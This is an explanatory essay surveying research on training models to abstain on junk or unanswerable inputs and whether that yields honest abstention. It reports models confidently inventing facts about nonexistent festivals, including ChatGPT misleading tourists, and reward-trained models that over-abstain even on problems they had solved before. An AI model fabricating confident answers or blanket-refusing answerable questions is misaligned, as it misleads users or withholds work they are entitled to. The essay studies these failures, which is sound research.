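# Does teaching models to be unsure on nonsense generalize to honest abstention?

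## Why models are confident about nonsense, and what honest abstention would be

Machine-learning systems that sort inputs or answer questions usually return an answer whatever the input. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a reply. *Confidence* is the probability a system assigns to its top answer, and *abstention* means declining to give a definite answer. Researchers have trained both kinds of system to be unsure, or to abstain, on inputs that have no right answer, such as images of random noise or questions about things that do not exist. They hope this will teach a model to do the same on ordinary questions it would get wrong. Nonsense inputs are very easy to produce, while those ordinary questions are harder to collect because they differ from one model to the next.

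In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested a network that sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes of animals and vehicles. They gave it smoothed random noise and photographs with their pixels shuffled. It named an animal or a vehicle every time, with an average confidence of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs.

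Language models have their own version of this. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 920 festival names, such as the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, by recombining pieces of real names and discarding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they asked what these festivals were about, Google's Gemma 3 12B described them as real in 95% of its replies, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so in under 5%. Models of similar size can evidently differ this much, so the failure is not a fixed property of language models.

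### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10, because only the gaps between scores matter. An input that fits every class badly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that fits a class well.

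A classifier with a fixed list of classes can come closest to "none of these" by spreading its probability evenly, with 10% on each of ten classes. A training method called outlier exposure aims for this output. Ordinary training doesn't teach the classifier to do this on strange inputs, because every training picture has a correct label from the list. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption, which is that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data.

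A language model also ends in a softmax, over a vocabulary of word fragments, but it can produce the words "I don't know". It may not have been trained to make those words likely at the right moment. The prompt can also remove the option, as appears to happen in a small demonstration in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), which used two questions about a picture with no picture attached. The paper reports that, given four items and a request to name the visible one in a single phrase, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall and GPT-5 Thinking chose a person's arm. The list had no entry for a missing image, which puts the model roughly in the classifier's position. Though this test was small, the behaviour is common enough that research described in *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the word "mirage" for confident, and often correct, answers about absent images. The correct ones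 presumably come from clues in the wording of the question.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for meaningless images that networks classify with high confidence. They started from random pixels or simple generated patterns, mutated them, kept any version that raised a network's confidence in some class, and repeated. For a network that reads handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with random pixels. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across classes was only 22%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or above. The generated patterns worked much better, reaching a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of them contained a feature of the target class, such as red stitching on white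 for a baseball.

Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "baseball" can then be far larger than the part that real baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside that region scores highly even if it doesn't resemble a baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained each network with an extra class for fooling images. After fifteen rounds of retraining the digit reader, the search still found new fooling images that it classified with 99.99% confidence. For the photograph classifier, the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures in the extra class. People had bred these pictures to look like real objects, using the same kind of pattern generator. The network had learned the generator's style, which is a *surface cue*, meaning a feature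 that marks the training examples of nonsense but does not track the model's chance of being right.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that in a large family of networks, those built from ReLU units, the problem gets worse without limit as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU unit passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

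A network of such units is piecewise linear. It cuts the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside any one region each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant, s_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave one and later return to it, and since there are finitely many, the path eventually enters a region and stays there. In that last region the gap between the top class k and a rival l is

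α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l),

which grows in proportion to α. Softmax exponentiates the gap, so the top probability tends to 100%. The scores 2, 1 and 0 gave 67%; multiply them by five and the top class gets 99.3%. The proof needs only that no two classes share the same v in a region, and it holds for almost every starting input. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common fix for overconfidence, merely postpones the effect. A rule that turns away low-confidence inputs will not catch these either.

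Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image cannot be scaled up forever. For the CIFAR-10 network, at least, this limit gave little protection against overconfidence. They scaled random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the pixels back into the legal range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images.

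They also proved that a different design, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly equal probability far from its training examples, because its scores fade with distance. The runaway confidence therefore comes from the architecture, not from classification itself. The theorem on runaway confidence also does not cover the attention layers of modern language models. For confident answers about invented festivals, the more likely explanation, which Jung and Gonen take from recent research, is that training encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain.

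### Four kinds of input

Confidence can go wrong on inputs that have little in common. *Junk inputs*, such as noise or scrambled words, have no right answer for the task. *Adversarial inputs* are the work of someone who searched for a way to mislead the model; they may start from junk, as fooling images do, or from a real photograph with tiny changes. *Out-of-scope inputs* are meaningful and look ordinary, but the system was not built to handle them. Then there are ordinary inputs, squarely within the task, that the model simply gets wrong. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network met all four:

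| What the network received | Kind of input | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Junk | 82.5% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | Adversarial | 100.0% |
| Photographs from the 100 classes of a sister dataset | Out-of-scope | 76.4% |
| Photographs of house numbers | Out-of-scope | 80.0% |
| Its own test photographs (8.9% misclassified) | Ordinary | 94.9% |

Oddly, the network was more confident about static than about photographs of unfamiliar objects. A fix for one type of input may not help with another.

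For language models, the closest equivalent of junk is the *unanswerable question*, which nobody could answer as posed because a premise is missing or false, or because the thing it names does not exist. Such questions are harder than noise because they read like any other question. The equivalent of an ordinary mistake is the *knowledge gap*, an answerable question that this particular model can't reliably answer.

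Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) reports that in September 2026 more than ten coaches of tourists reached the Romanian village of Jurilovca for a fish-soup festival that was not taking place. Several tourists told the mayor that ChatGPT had confirmed the event, and he got the same false answer when he tried it himself. Travel agencies were also to blame, because they had been advertising the festival since early summer without asking the organisers, and ChatGPT had probably picked up their error. The festival has existed since 2009, so asking whether it was on that weekend was a sensible question, and the correct answer was no.

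The useful doubt there was about *whether the answer is right*. Doubt about *what the input is* would not have helped. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, also separates the two, with one function for how answerable a query is and another for the model's confidence in its response. Either doubt can occur without the other. For example, a cat seen through frosted glass is a strange input, but "cat" may still be correct. Training on junk directly teaches only doubt about the input, so the central question is whether doubt about the answer comes with it.

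Some evidence suggests that abstaining on nonsense and honest abstention are connected even before any special training. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.78 with rates on rare real names, but at only 0.31 with rates on common real names. General caution would presumably have raised all three rates together, so it can't fully explain this pattern. However, these rates are calculated over whole datasets, so they don't show whether a model abstains on the right questions.

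### What honest abstention requires

*Honest abstention* means abstaining only because the model's own chance of being right is low. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, estimate that chance by sampling several answers to the same question and counting the correct ones. If three of ten samples name the right dwarf from *The Lord of the Rings*, the model's expected accuracy on that question is 30%. A model that abstains honestly should pass three tests.

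- Abstention rises as the chance of being right falls. A model that rejects every invented festival, yet answers without hesitation where it is right one time in five, fails.
- The pattern holds when topic and wording change. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash does poorly on wording. In Jung and Gonen's tests it treated invented events, works and places as real in 9% of replies when the question was whether they existed, and in 31% when the question was what they were.
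- Abstention stays low on questions that the model answers correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, so good at resisting invented festivals, also tended to abstain more than other models on common real things, so part of its good record may be plain reluctance.

*Safety refusal*, unlike honest abstention, means declining because a request is harmful, whether or not the model could answer correctly. A model that can give accurate instructions for making a poison should still withhold them. In Yang and colleagues' account, people decide what counts as harmful, while the model's abilities determine what counts as unknown. Wen and colleagues group both under abstention, which is reasonable for a survey, but a raw count of refusals cannot show which of the two a training method has increased.

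### Measuring it

Suppose a model answers ten questions with these confidences:

| Confidence | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often its answers are right. Here the average confidence is 67.5% and six of the ten answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 7.5 points on average. A proper check compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level (about 80% of answers given at 80% confidence should be right) and needs far more than ten questions.

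If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, it answers five of the ten questions, so its *coverage*, the share of inputs answered, is 50%. One of those five answers is wrong, so its *selective risk*, the error rate among answered questions, is 20%, compared with an error rate of 40% without abstention. Its *over-abstention*, the share of questions it would have answered correctly but now declines, is two of six, or 33%. Yang and colleagues call this share the over-conservativeness score. They pair it with a prudence score, which measures how often the model abstains on questions it cannot get right, here three times out of four. Lowering the threshold to 45% would raise coverage to 80% and reduce over-abstention to zero, with a selective risk of 25%. The same model can therefore look better or worse depending on which threshold is reported.

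*AUROC* doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and random guessing gives 50%. With right answers as the positive cases, the table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 83%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it at 83%. Calibration would be poor, though, because the average confidence would be 34% on answers that are right 60% of the time.

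It also matters which cases are being ranked. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also has an AUROC of 83%, but for telling real photographs from noise. That is weak in practice, because a threshold that keeps 95% of the photographs also keeps 82% of the noise. Training could raise this AUROC to 100% by lowering confidence on noise alone, without changing how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones on real photographs.

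## Three ways to train a model to be unsure

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Classifiers usually train on *cross-entropy*, which is −log p when the network gives a picture's correct class probability p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.02 at a probability of 98% and 2.30 at 10%. The loss keeps falling until p reaches 100%, so ordinary training keeps pushing the network toward certainty on pictures it can classify.

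Researchers have trained models to be unsure in three main ways. Some penalize confidence itself. Others add unrelated examples and train the model to spread its probability evenly across the possible answers to them. A third group lets the model decline to answer for a fixed penalty.

### The confidence penalty

In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) used a *confidence penalty*, a training term that punishes concentrated output probabilities. It relies on entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when K classes share it evenly. The loss for one training example with correct class y is

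−log p_y − βH

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The paper aims to improve accuracy, not to detect nonsense better. A network that puts all its probability on one class has often memorised its training set, and its output doesn't show which wrong answers are nearly right. For a photograph of a BMW, the paper argues, it is better to give "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion than the reverse.

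The amount of doubt this produces depends heavily on β. Suppose there are ten classes and the label is perfectly predictable. At the minimum of the loss the nine wrong classes share the leftover probability equally, and setting the derivative to zero gives

log(9p / (1 − p)) = 1 / (βp)

for the confidence p. With β = 1, the value that worked best for handwritten digits, the solution is 48%. With β = 0.1, the best value for CIFAR-10, it is 99.96%. Pereyra and colleagues chose these values for accuracy on held-out pictures, so neither figure has anything to do with how often the network is right. The digit network got nearly 99% of its test pictures right, which would make 48% far too low.

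The penalty also applies to every training example, easy or hard. It can make a network less overconfident on average, but it doesn't directly train the network which answers to doubt. If it lowered all confidences without changing their order, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones would stay the same.

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) pushes the model toward uncertainty only on artificial inputs. It keeps plain cross-entropy on real pictures. On generated ones it adds β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the network's output, a measure of mismatch that is zero when every class gets the same probability. Pereyra and colleagues' entropy penalty can be rewritten as the same kind of divergence with the two distributions swapped, but it can never exceed β log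 K, so strong evidence for one class can outweigh it. Lee and colleagues' term grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero.

The artificial inputs come from a generator, a second network trained alongside the classifier. The generator is rewarded for pictures on which the classifier's output is close to uniform, and also for pictures that a third network cannot distinguish from real ones. Together, these rewards should produce examples at the edge of the real data. Lee and colleagues aimed for the edge because the space of possible junk is far too large to sample. In a demonstration with two clusters of points in a plane, training with 100 artificial points scattered over the whole area left the classifier overconfident just outside the clusters. When the 100 points came from a smaller box around the clusters, the classifier was confident only on the clusters. They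 hoped that training on pictures at the edge would likewise make the classifier unsure about pictures farther from the real data.

### Outlier exposure

*Outlier exposure* replaces the generator with a large collection of real but unrelated examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), who introduced it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used photographs scraped from the web for their CIFAR-10 classifier, after removing any that also appear in CIFAR. For text classifiers they used sentences from Wikipedia. They took networks that could already do their task and trained them a little further, for ten passes through the data in most of the image experiments and two in the text ones, on the loss

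E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x)]

Here f_k(x) is the probability that the network gives class k. The left-hand term is the average cross-entropy on real labelled examples. The right-hand term is the average cross-entropy to the uniform distribution on outliers, which is lowest when each class gets 1/K. This term differs from Lee and colleagues' divergence only by a constant, so the main change is the source of the examples. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which barely affected accuracy. The method markedly improved detection of kinds of outliers that they had not tuned it on.

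It is possible to work out what a perfectly trained classifier would output. Let p_in(x) be the density of real examples at the input x, meaning how common inputs like x are among them, and p_out(x) the density of outliers. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of class y for a real example at x. The contribution of the point x to the loss is then

−Σ_y w_y log f_y(x), with w_y = p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/K.

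The probabilities f_y must sum to one. Under that constraint, a sum of this form is smallest when each f_y is proportional to its weight w_y. (A Lagrange multiplier makes w_y/f_y the same for all classes.) The weights add up to p_in(x) + λ p_out(x), so

f_y(x) = [p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)].

With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and a true probability of 98% for the top class, the confidence is 98% where there are no outliers. It falls to (0.98 + 0.05)/1.5, or about 69%, where real examples and outliers are equally common, and to 10% where there are only outliers.

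*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives an equivalent formula, in which the output is a mixture of the ordinary classifier's answer and an even spread across the classes, weighted by the probability that the input is real. The model's confidence therefore combines uncertainty about whether the input is real with uncertainty about its class. A confidence of 69% could come from a clear picture of a truck in a region where outliers are common, or from an ambiguous picture, in a region with no outliers, that is a truck 69% of the time and a car otherwise.

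Where there are no outliers, the formula reduces to p(y|x), which is also the ideal output of ordinary training. So if the outliers look nothing like the photographs that a classifier mixes up, outlier exposure doesn't change the target on those photographs. Any improvement on them has to come indirectly, through what the network learns about outliers.

The formula is also undefined (0/0) where both densities are zero. The loss doesn't constrain the output there, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to choose outliers that cover the whole input space. However, their argument concerns an ideal classifier with unlimited data, and a finite sample of photographs leaves most of that space empty.

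Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) studied this gap in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a small ReLU network on two clusters in a plane, placing outliers only near the edges of the clusters. As Lee and colleagues recommend, they trained the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes on these outliers. The network was still highly confident at many points further out. This fits Hein and colleagues' theorem on runaway confidence, because the training had not forced the class scores to grow at the same rate far from the data. Lee and colleagues' own demonstration had worked on a similar problem, perhaps because their artificial points filled a box around the clusters instead of staying close to the edges. The problem disappeared when Vernekar and colleagues scattered outliers over the whole area, which is easy in two dimensions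 but infeasible for images with thousands of pixel values.

### The reject option

A *reject option* is an extra "no answer" output with its own penalty or reward. Chow described the best rule for using one in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a penalty of c, and a right answer has none. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p. Rejecting is better when 1 − p is greater than c, so the system should answer only when p exceeds 1 − c. If the penalty for rejection is 0.15, it should answer only when p is above 85%.

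Chow's rule uses the true probability, but a network's confidence is only an estimate of it, and often a poor one on junk inputs. However, applying the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A network can therefore learn when to reject directly, without first learning calibrated probabilities.

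The simplest design adds a reject class and trains it on outliers, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their fooling images. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal network gives this class the probability that the input is an outlier. In the earlier example, with equal densities and outliers counting half as much as real examples, the reject class gets 33% and the top class 65%. The picture that might be a truck or a car, with no outliers nearby, gets 0% for the reject class and 69% for its top class. The output therefore separates doubt about the input from doubt about the answer, which outlier exposure does not do. In practice, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the two methods detect outliers about equally well when trained in the same way.

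An extra class may also help far from the data. Vernekar and colleagues trained a network with a reject class on the same edge-only outliers that had left their other network overconfident, and it correctly rejected the distant points. Such a network's confidence still grows with distance from the data, but if the reject class's score grows fastest in every direction, the network becomes ever more certain that it should reject. They could not prove that training makes the reject class's score grow fastest, and they expect this to depend on how completely the outliers surround the real data.

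It is also possible to train an abstention class without any outliers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) treat classification as a bet in *Deep Gamblers*. The network divides its stake among the classes and a reserve r. Whatever it places on the correct class pays back o times the amount, the reserve comes back unchanged, and the rest is lost. The loss for an example with correct class y is

−log(o·f_y + r).

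When the payoff is 2 and the top class is correct with probability p, the best reserve is 2(1 − p) for any p above 50%. So the network should hold back 4% of its stake when p is 98%, and 80% when p is 60%. At 50% or below, it should hold back the entire stake. The payoff has to lie between 1 and the number of classes, because outside that range the best strategy is always to hold back everything or always to bet everything. In a small test with two overlapping clusters, the trained network rejected points in the overlap, as intended, and also points in a distant third cluster that was absent from training.

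*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) links abstention more explicitly to the model's own performance. For each training picture, it keeps a running average, t, of the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss gives weight t to that label and weight 1 − t to the abstention class. If the average for a blurry picture is 30%, the network's target for that picture is 30% on the label and 70% on abstention.

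Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, put the decision in a separate part of the network. One output head f predicts the class, and another, g, produces a number between 0 and 1 that says whether to use the prediction. The main part of the loss is an average of the prediction losses weighted by g:

Σ g(x) ℓ(f(x), y) / Σ g(x) + λ max(0, c − ḡ)²

In this formula, c is the target coverage and ḡ is the average value of g. Suppose four pictures have a loss of 0.1 each and a fifth has a loss of 3. The average over all five is 0.68, but setting g to zero on the fifth lowers it to 0.1. A network could minimize this term alone by selecting only a few very easy pictures, so the squared term adds a penalty whenever coverage falls below the target. An auxiliary head, used only in training, predicts the class of every picture, so the shared layers still learn from the pictures that g leaves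 out.

On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered everything and 0.86% at 80% coverage. Thresholding the confidence of an ordinary network gave 1.05% at the same coverage, so most of the benefit was available without the special training. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) casts further doubt on the separate head, g, reporting that SelectiveNet selects better when it uses its plain softmax confidence instead.

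### Scoring a language model that can abstain

A language model can already write "I don't know", but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing instead. Most major benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

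Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a different scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* A correct answer earns 1 − τ, an error loses τ and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than τ. With τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a mistake scores −0.85. Answering therefore raises the expected score by 0.05 for a model that is right 90% of the time on some type of question, and lowers it by 0.15 for one that is right 70% of the time. Answering only when p exceeds τ is Chow's rule again, with a rejection cost of 1 − τ.

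Other versions of the rule differ only in scale. Kalai and colleagues propose giving one point for a correct answer and deducting τ/(1 − τ) for a mistake, or 5.67 points at τ = 0.85. They would also state the threshold in the question, so that one model could adapt to different stakes. Many training methods fix the penalty instead. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty of λ per mistake corresponds to a confidence threshold of λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL, for example, deducts one point, so its threshold is 50%.

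Reinforcement learning can use the score to train a model. The model writes several replies to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model, on trivia questions. They also tried leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector, which is closer to SelectiveNet's separate head. They collected four answers to each of 2,000 questions, marked all 8,000 right or wrong, and trained the selector to predict the mark from the question and the answer alone. The selector then decides whether the user sees an answer or "I don't know".

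Terven and colleagues note that the scoring rule is an incentive and does not ensure that the model can estimate p accurately. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions overall and τ = 0.85. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy is never to answer, because answering everything scores −0.25 per question and abstaining on everything scores 0. If it can instead identify a half of the questions on which it is right 95% of the time, and is right on only 25% of the rest, answering just the better half scores 0.05 per question, averaged over all questions. The same reward can therefore lead a model to answer selectively or not at all, depending on how well it can detect which of its answers are likely to be right.

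Both problems occur in practice. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which this type of training led to constant abstention. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the small model under a heavy penalty abstained even on problems it had always solved before training.

### Labels by origin and labels by error

All of these methods except Pereyra and colleagues' penalty need a way to choose which examples the model should be unsure about. Some label examples *by origin*, based on where they came from, and others label them *by error*, based on whether the model itself got them wrong.

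| Training method | Examples that call for doubt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Generated edge examples | Anything from the generator | Origin |
| Outlier exposure | Anything from the outlier collection | Origin |
| Reject class filled with outliers | Anything from the outlier collection | Origin |
| Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training, SelectiveNet | Training examples that the network predicts badly | Error |
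| Answer-or-abstain score | Questions that the model answers wrongly | Error |

The distinction resembles an older one in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), which separates novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot recover the right answer. According to the survey, a rejector that works independently of the predictor is typically useful only for novelty rejection, because it has no access to the predictor's mistakes.

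Labelling examples by origin is easy, because nobody has to know the right answer to an outlier and the same collection works for any model. But these labels can be wrong about when a model should be unsure. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from their outliers, yet a web collection of that size very probably still contained other pictures of cats and trucks. Outlier exposure pushes the classifier towards 10% confidence on those as well, even when it would have named them correctly. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) objects to origin labels for this reason, and argues that a system should reject the examples it gets wrong and keep the rest, whichever dataset they come from.

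Error labels match honest abstention much more closely, but they are harder to obtain because someone has to know the right answers. They also record one model's mistakes at one point in training, so they go out of date as it learns. A classifier that has memorised its training pictures makes almost no mistakes on them, which leaves few errors to learn from. And however carefully someone marks a model's answers to ordinary questions, those labels give it no training on nonsense.

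A system that will receive both real examples and outliers needs to recognize both its likely errors and the outliers. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that Chow's rule can fail on such a mix if it uses only the class probabilities for real examples. A better rule combines a score for likely error with a score for being an outlier. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also concludes that the optimal strategy has to trade off detecting likely errors against detecting outliers.

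The choice of training questions can also blur the distinction. An answer-or-abstain score needs no special rule for an invented festival, because every description of it is an error and only abstaining avoids the loss. Suppose the training set consists only of invented festivals and easy questions that the model always answers correctly. The score still labels by error, but every error comes from the invented festivals. A model could then earn the maximum score by recognising what made-up festival names look like, without estimating its own chance of being right.

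## Three answers to whether the training generalizes

A model that abstains on invented festivals may have learned just the style of made-up names, and only new questions can show whether it has learned more. There are roughly three views on how it will handle them. On the *surface-cue* view, the training teaches the model to recognise the kinds of junk it has seen. On the *latent-awareness* view, the training connects the model's existing signal of doubt to its behaviour. On the *own-errors* view, nonsense alone cannot produce honest abstention, because it does not show the model which ordinary questions it gets wrong.

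### The surface-cue view

1. Training on outliers determines a network's output on those outliers and on inputs very like them. It leaves the output on everything else open.
2. The network learns whichever feature most cheaply separates the training outliers from the real examples.
3. A feature that separates one kind of junk from real examples often fails on another kind.
4. Low confidence therefore shows that an input resembles junk from the training set.

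The generator's style that gave away Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's fooling images is a good example of a cheap feature.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the fullest recent case that such features do not carry over. They start with ordinary training, which can teach a classifier to tell cars from trucks without teaching it what distinguishes either from a dog. If the dog shares the features that mark trucks, the classifier will confidently label it a truck.

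Training a network on outliers can make it learn more features, but perhaps only ones that help identify those outliers. Li and colleagues took a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and found the 32 combinations of its internal features that best separated ImageNet photographs from one set of unfamiliar objects. Using only these combinations improved detection of that set but made detection of two others, textures and wildlife photographs, significantly worse. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

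The claim that features fail to carry over is also the easiest to dispute, partly on evidence from the same paper. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, it became better at detecting most of the new kinds of object they tried, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had found. Handwritten digits were the exception, probably because they look unlike photographs. A network that had learned only a quirk of its training outliers should not improve this widely. The variety of the outliers may explain the difference. A network can separate outliers that all share a style by that style alone, but when they show hundreds of kinds of object, no single quirk is enough, and the simplest feature that works may be a better description of the real classes.

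However, outlier exposure also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, such as noisy ones. A classifier should still recognize these objects rather than abstain.

### The latent-awareness view

Li and colleagues accept that training on larger and more varied data helps, because a network then learns more features that could mark an input as unfamiliar. Language models learn from an enormous range of text before anyone trains them to abstain, so they may already have such features.

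1. A pretrained language model already represents, somewhere in its internal state, whether it can answer a question.
2. Later training on tasks that always have a solution teaches it to answer anyway.
3. A little practice at abstaining connects the existing signal to behaviour.
4. Because the signal covers many kinds of question, the new abstention will too.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), is an early source for the idea that models contain such a signal. The team gave language models an extra output that estimates the chance of answering a question correctly. They trained it on trivia questions to predict the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. The output also helped identify which arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems the model could solve, though its estimates were poorly calibrated on these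 new tasks. Its estimates rose when the prompt included a relevant document, although the training had used only questions without documents.

Kadavath and colleagues note that the output might reflect a question's general difficulty rather than whether this particular model can answer it, so they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's, but the effects were small. Their training also used the model's real successes and failures, so the results support the existence of a signal but provide little evidence about whether practice on nonsense would be enough to connect that signal to the output.

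Some evidence suggests that later training hides the signal without destroying it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar loss of calibration in models tuned on human feedback, but rescaling the scores by a constant repaired much of it. This rescaling cannot add information about which answers are right, so the information must have survived the tuning.

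Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, make the boldest case that a little training is enough. One of their problems asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the initial rate. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning, often detects such gaps. But even when its reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise, the model still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

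Li and Gu made a frozen copy of the model and instructed it to answer answerable questions and abstain from the rest. They then trained the original, without the instruction, to match the copy's word probabilities. They used only the payphone problem, for ten updates. On a test set that included history and graduate-level science, the share of unanswerable questions the model handled correctly rose from 47% to 86%. When they trained instead on a version with the missing rate restored, the share was 46%. A surface cue can't easily explain the improvement, since both versions are about payphones and only one helped.

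However, the test questions were either answerable or unanswerable as posed. Reading a problem can show a model that a rate is missing, but not that it has misremembered a date. The results on answerable questions are less encouraging. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 90.6% of them correctly and abstained on none. After training, it answered 87.1% correctly and abstained on 3.2%, so the share it failed without abstaining went from 9.4% to 9.7%. There were only about 340 such questions, but the results give no sign that the model had begun to abstain where it would otherwise have made a mistake.

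*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes confident answers to unanswerable questions as a failure of control, not knowledge, because internal signals of unanswerability were present but often too weak to prevent an answer. Here too, the signals concern whether a question has an answer.

The main objection is that the internal signal may not measure the chance of being right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that it mostly reflects whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Inside the model, this mistake looks much like recalling a true fact.

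To test the idea, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they counted it as an error of association. They then trained the model to refuse on one type of error while still answering the questions it had got right. It learned to refuse on 82% of the errors that did not come from a strong association, but on only 33% of those that did. Errors of association are also common for the most popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of Llama 3 8B's answers on those subjects and other errors made up 34%, so about three in ten mistakes were the kind that is hard to refuse.

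If Cheang and colleagues are right, much of the latent signal reflects whether the subject is familiar more than whether the answer is correct. That would fit Jung and Gonen's finding that models which abstain more on invented names also abstain more on rare real ones. Connecting such a signal to behaviour would help a model abstain when asked about a festival that never existed, but would help much less with a well-known festival that is not taking place this weekend.

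### The own-errors view

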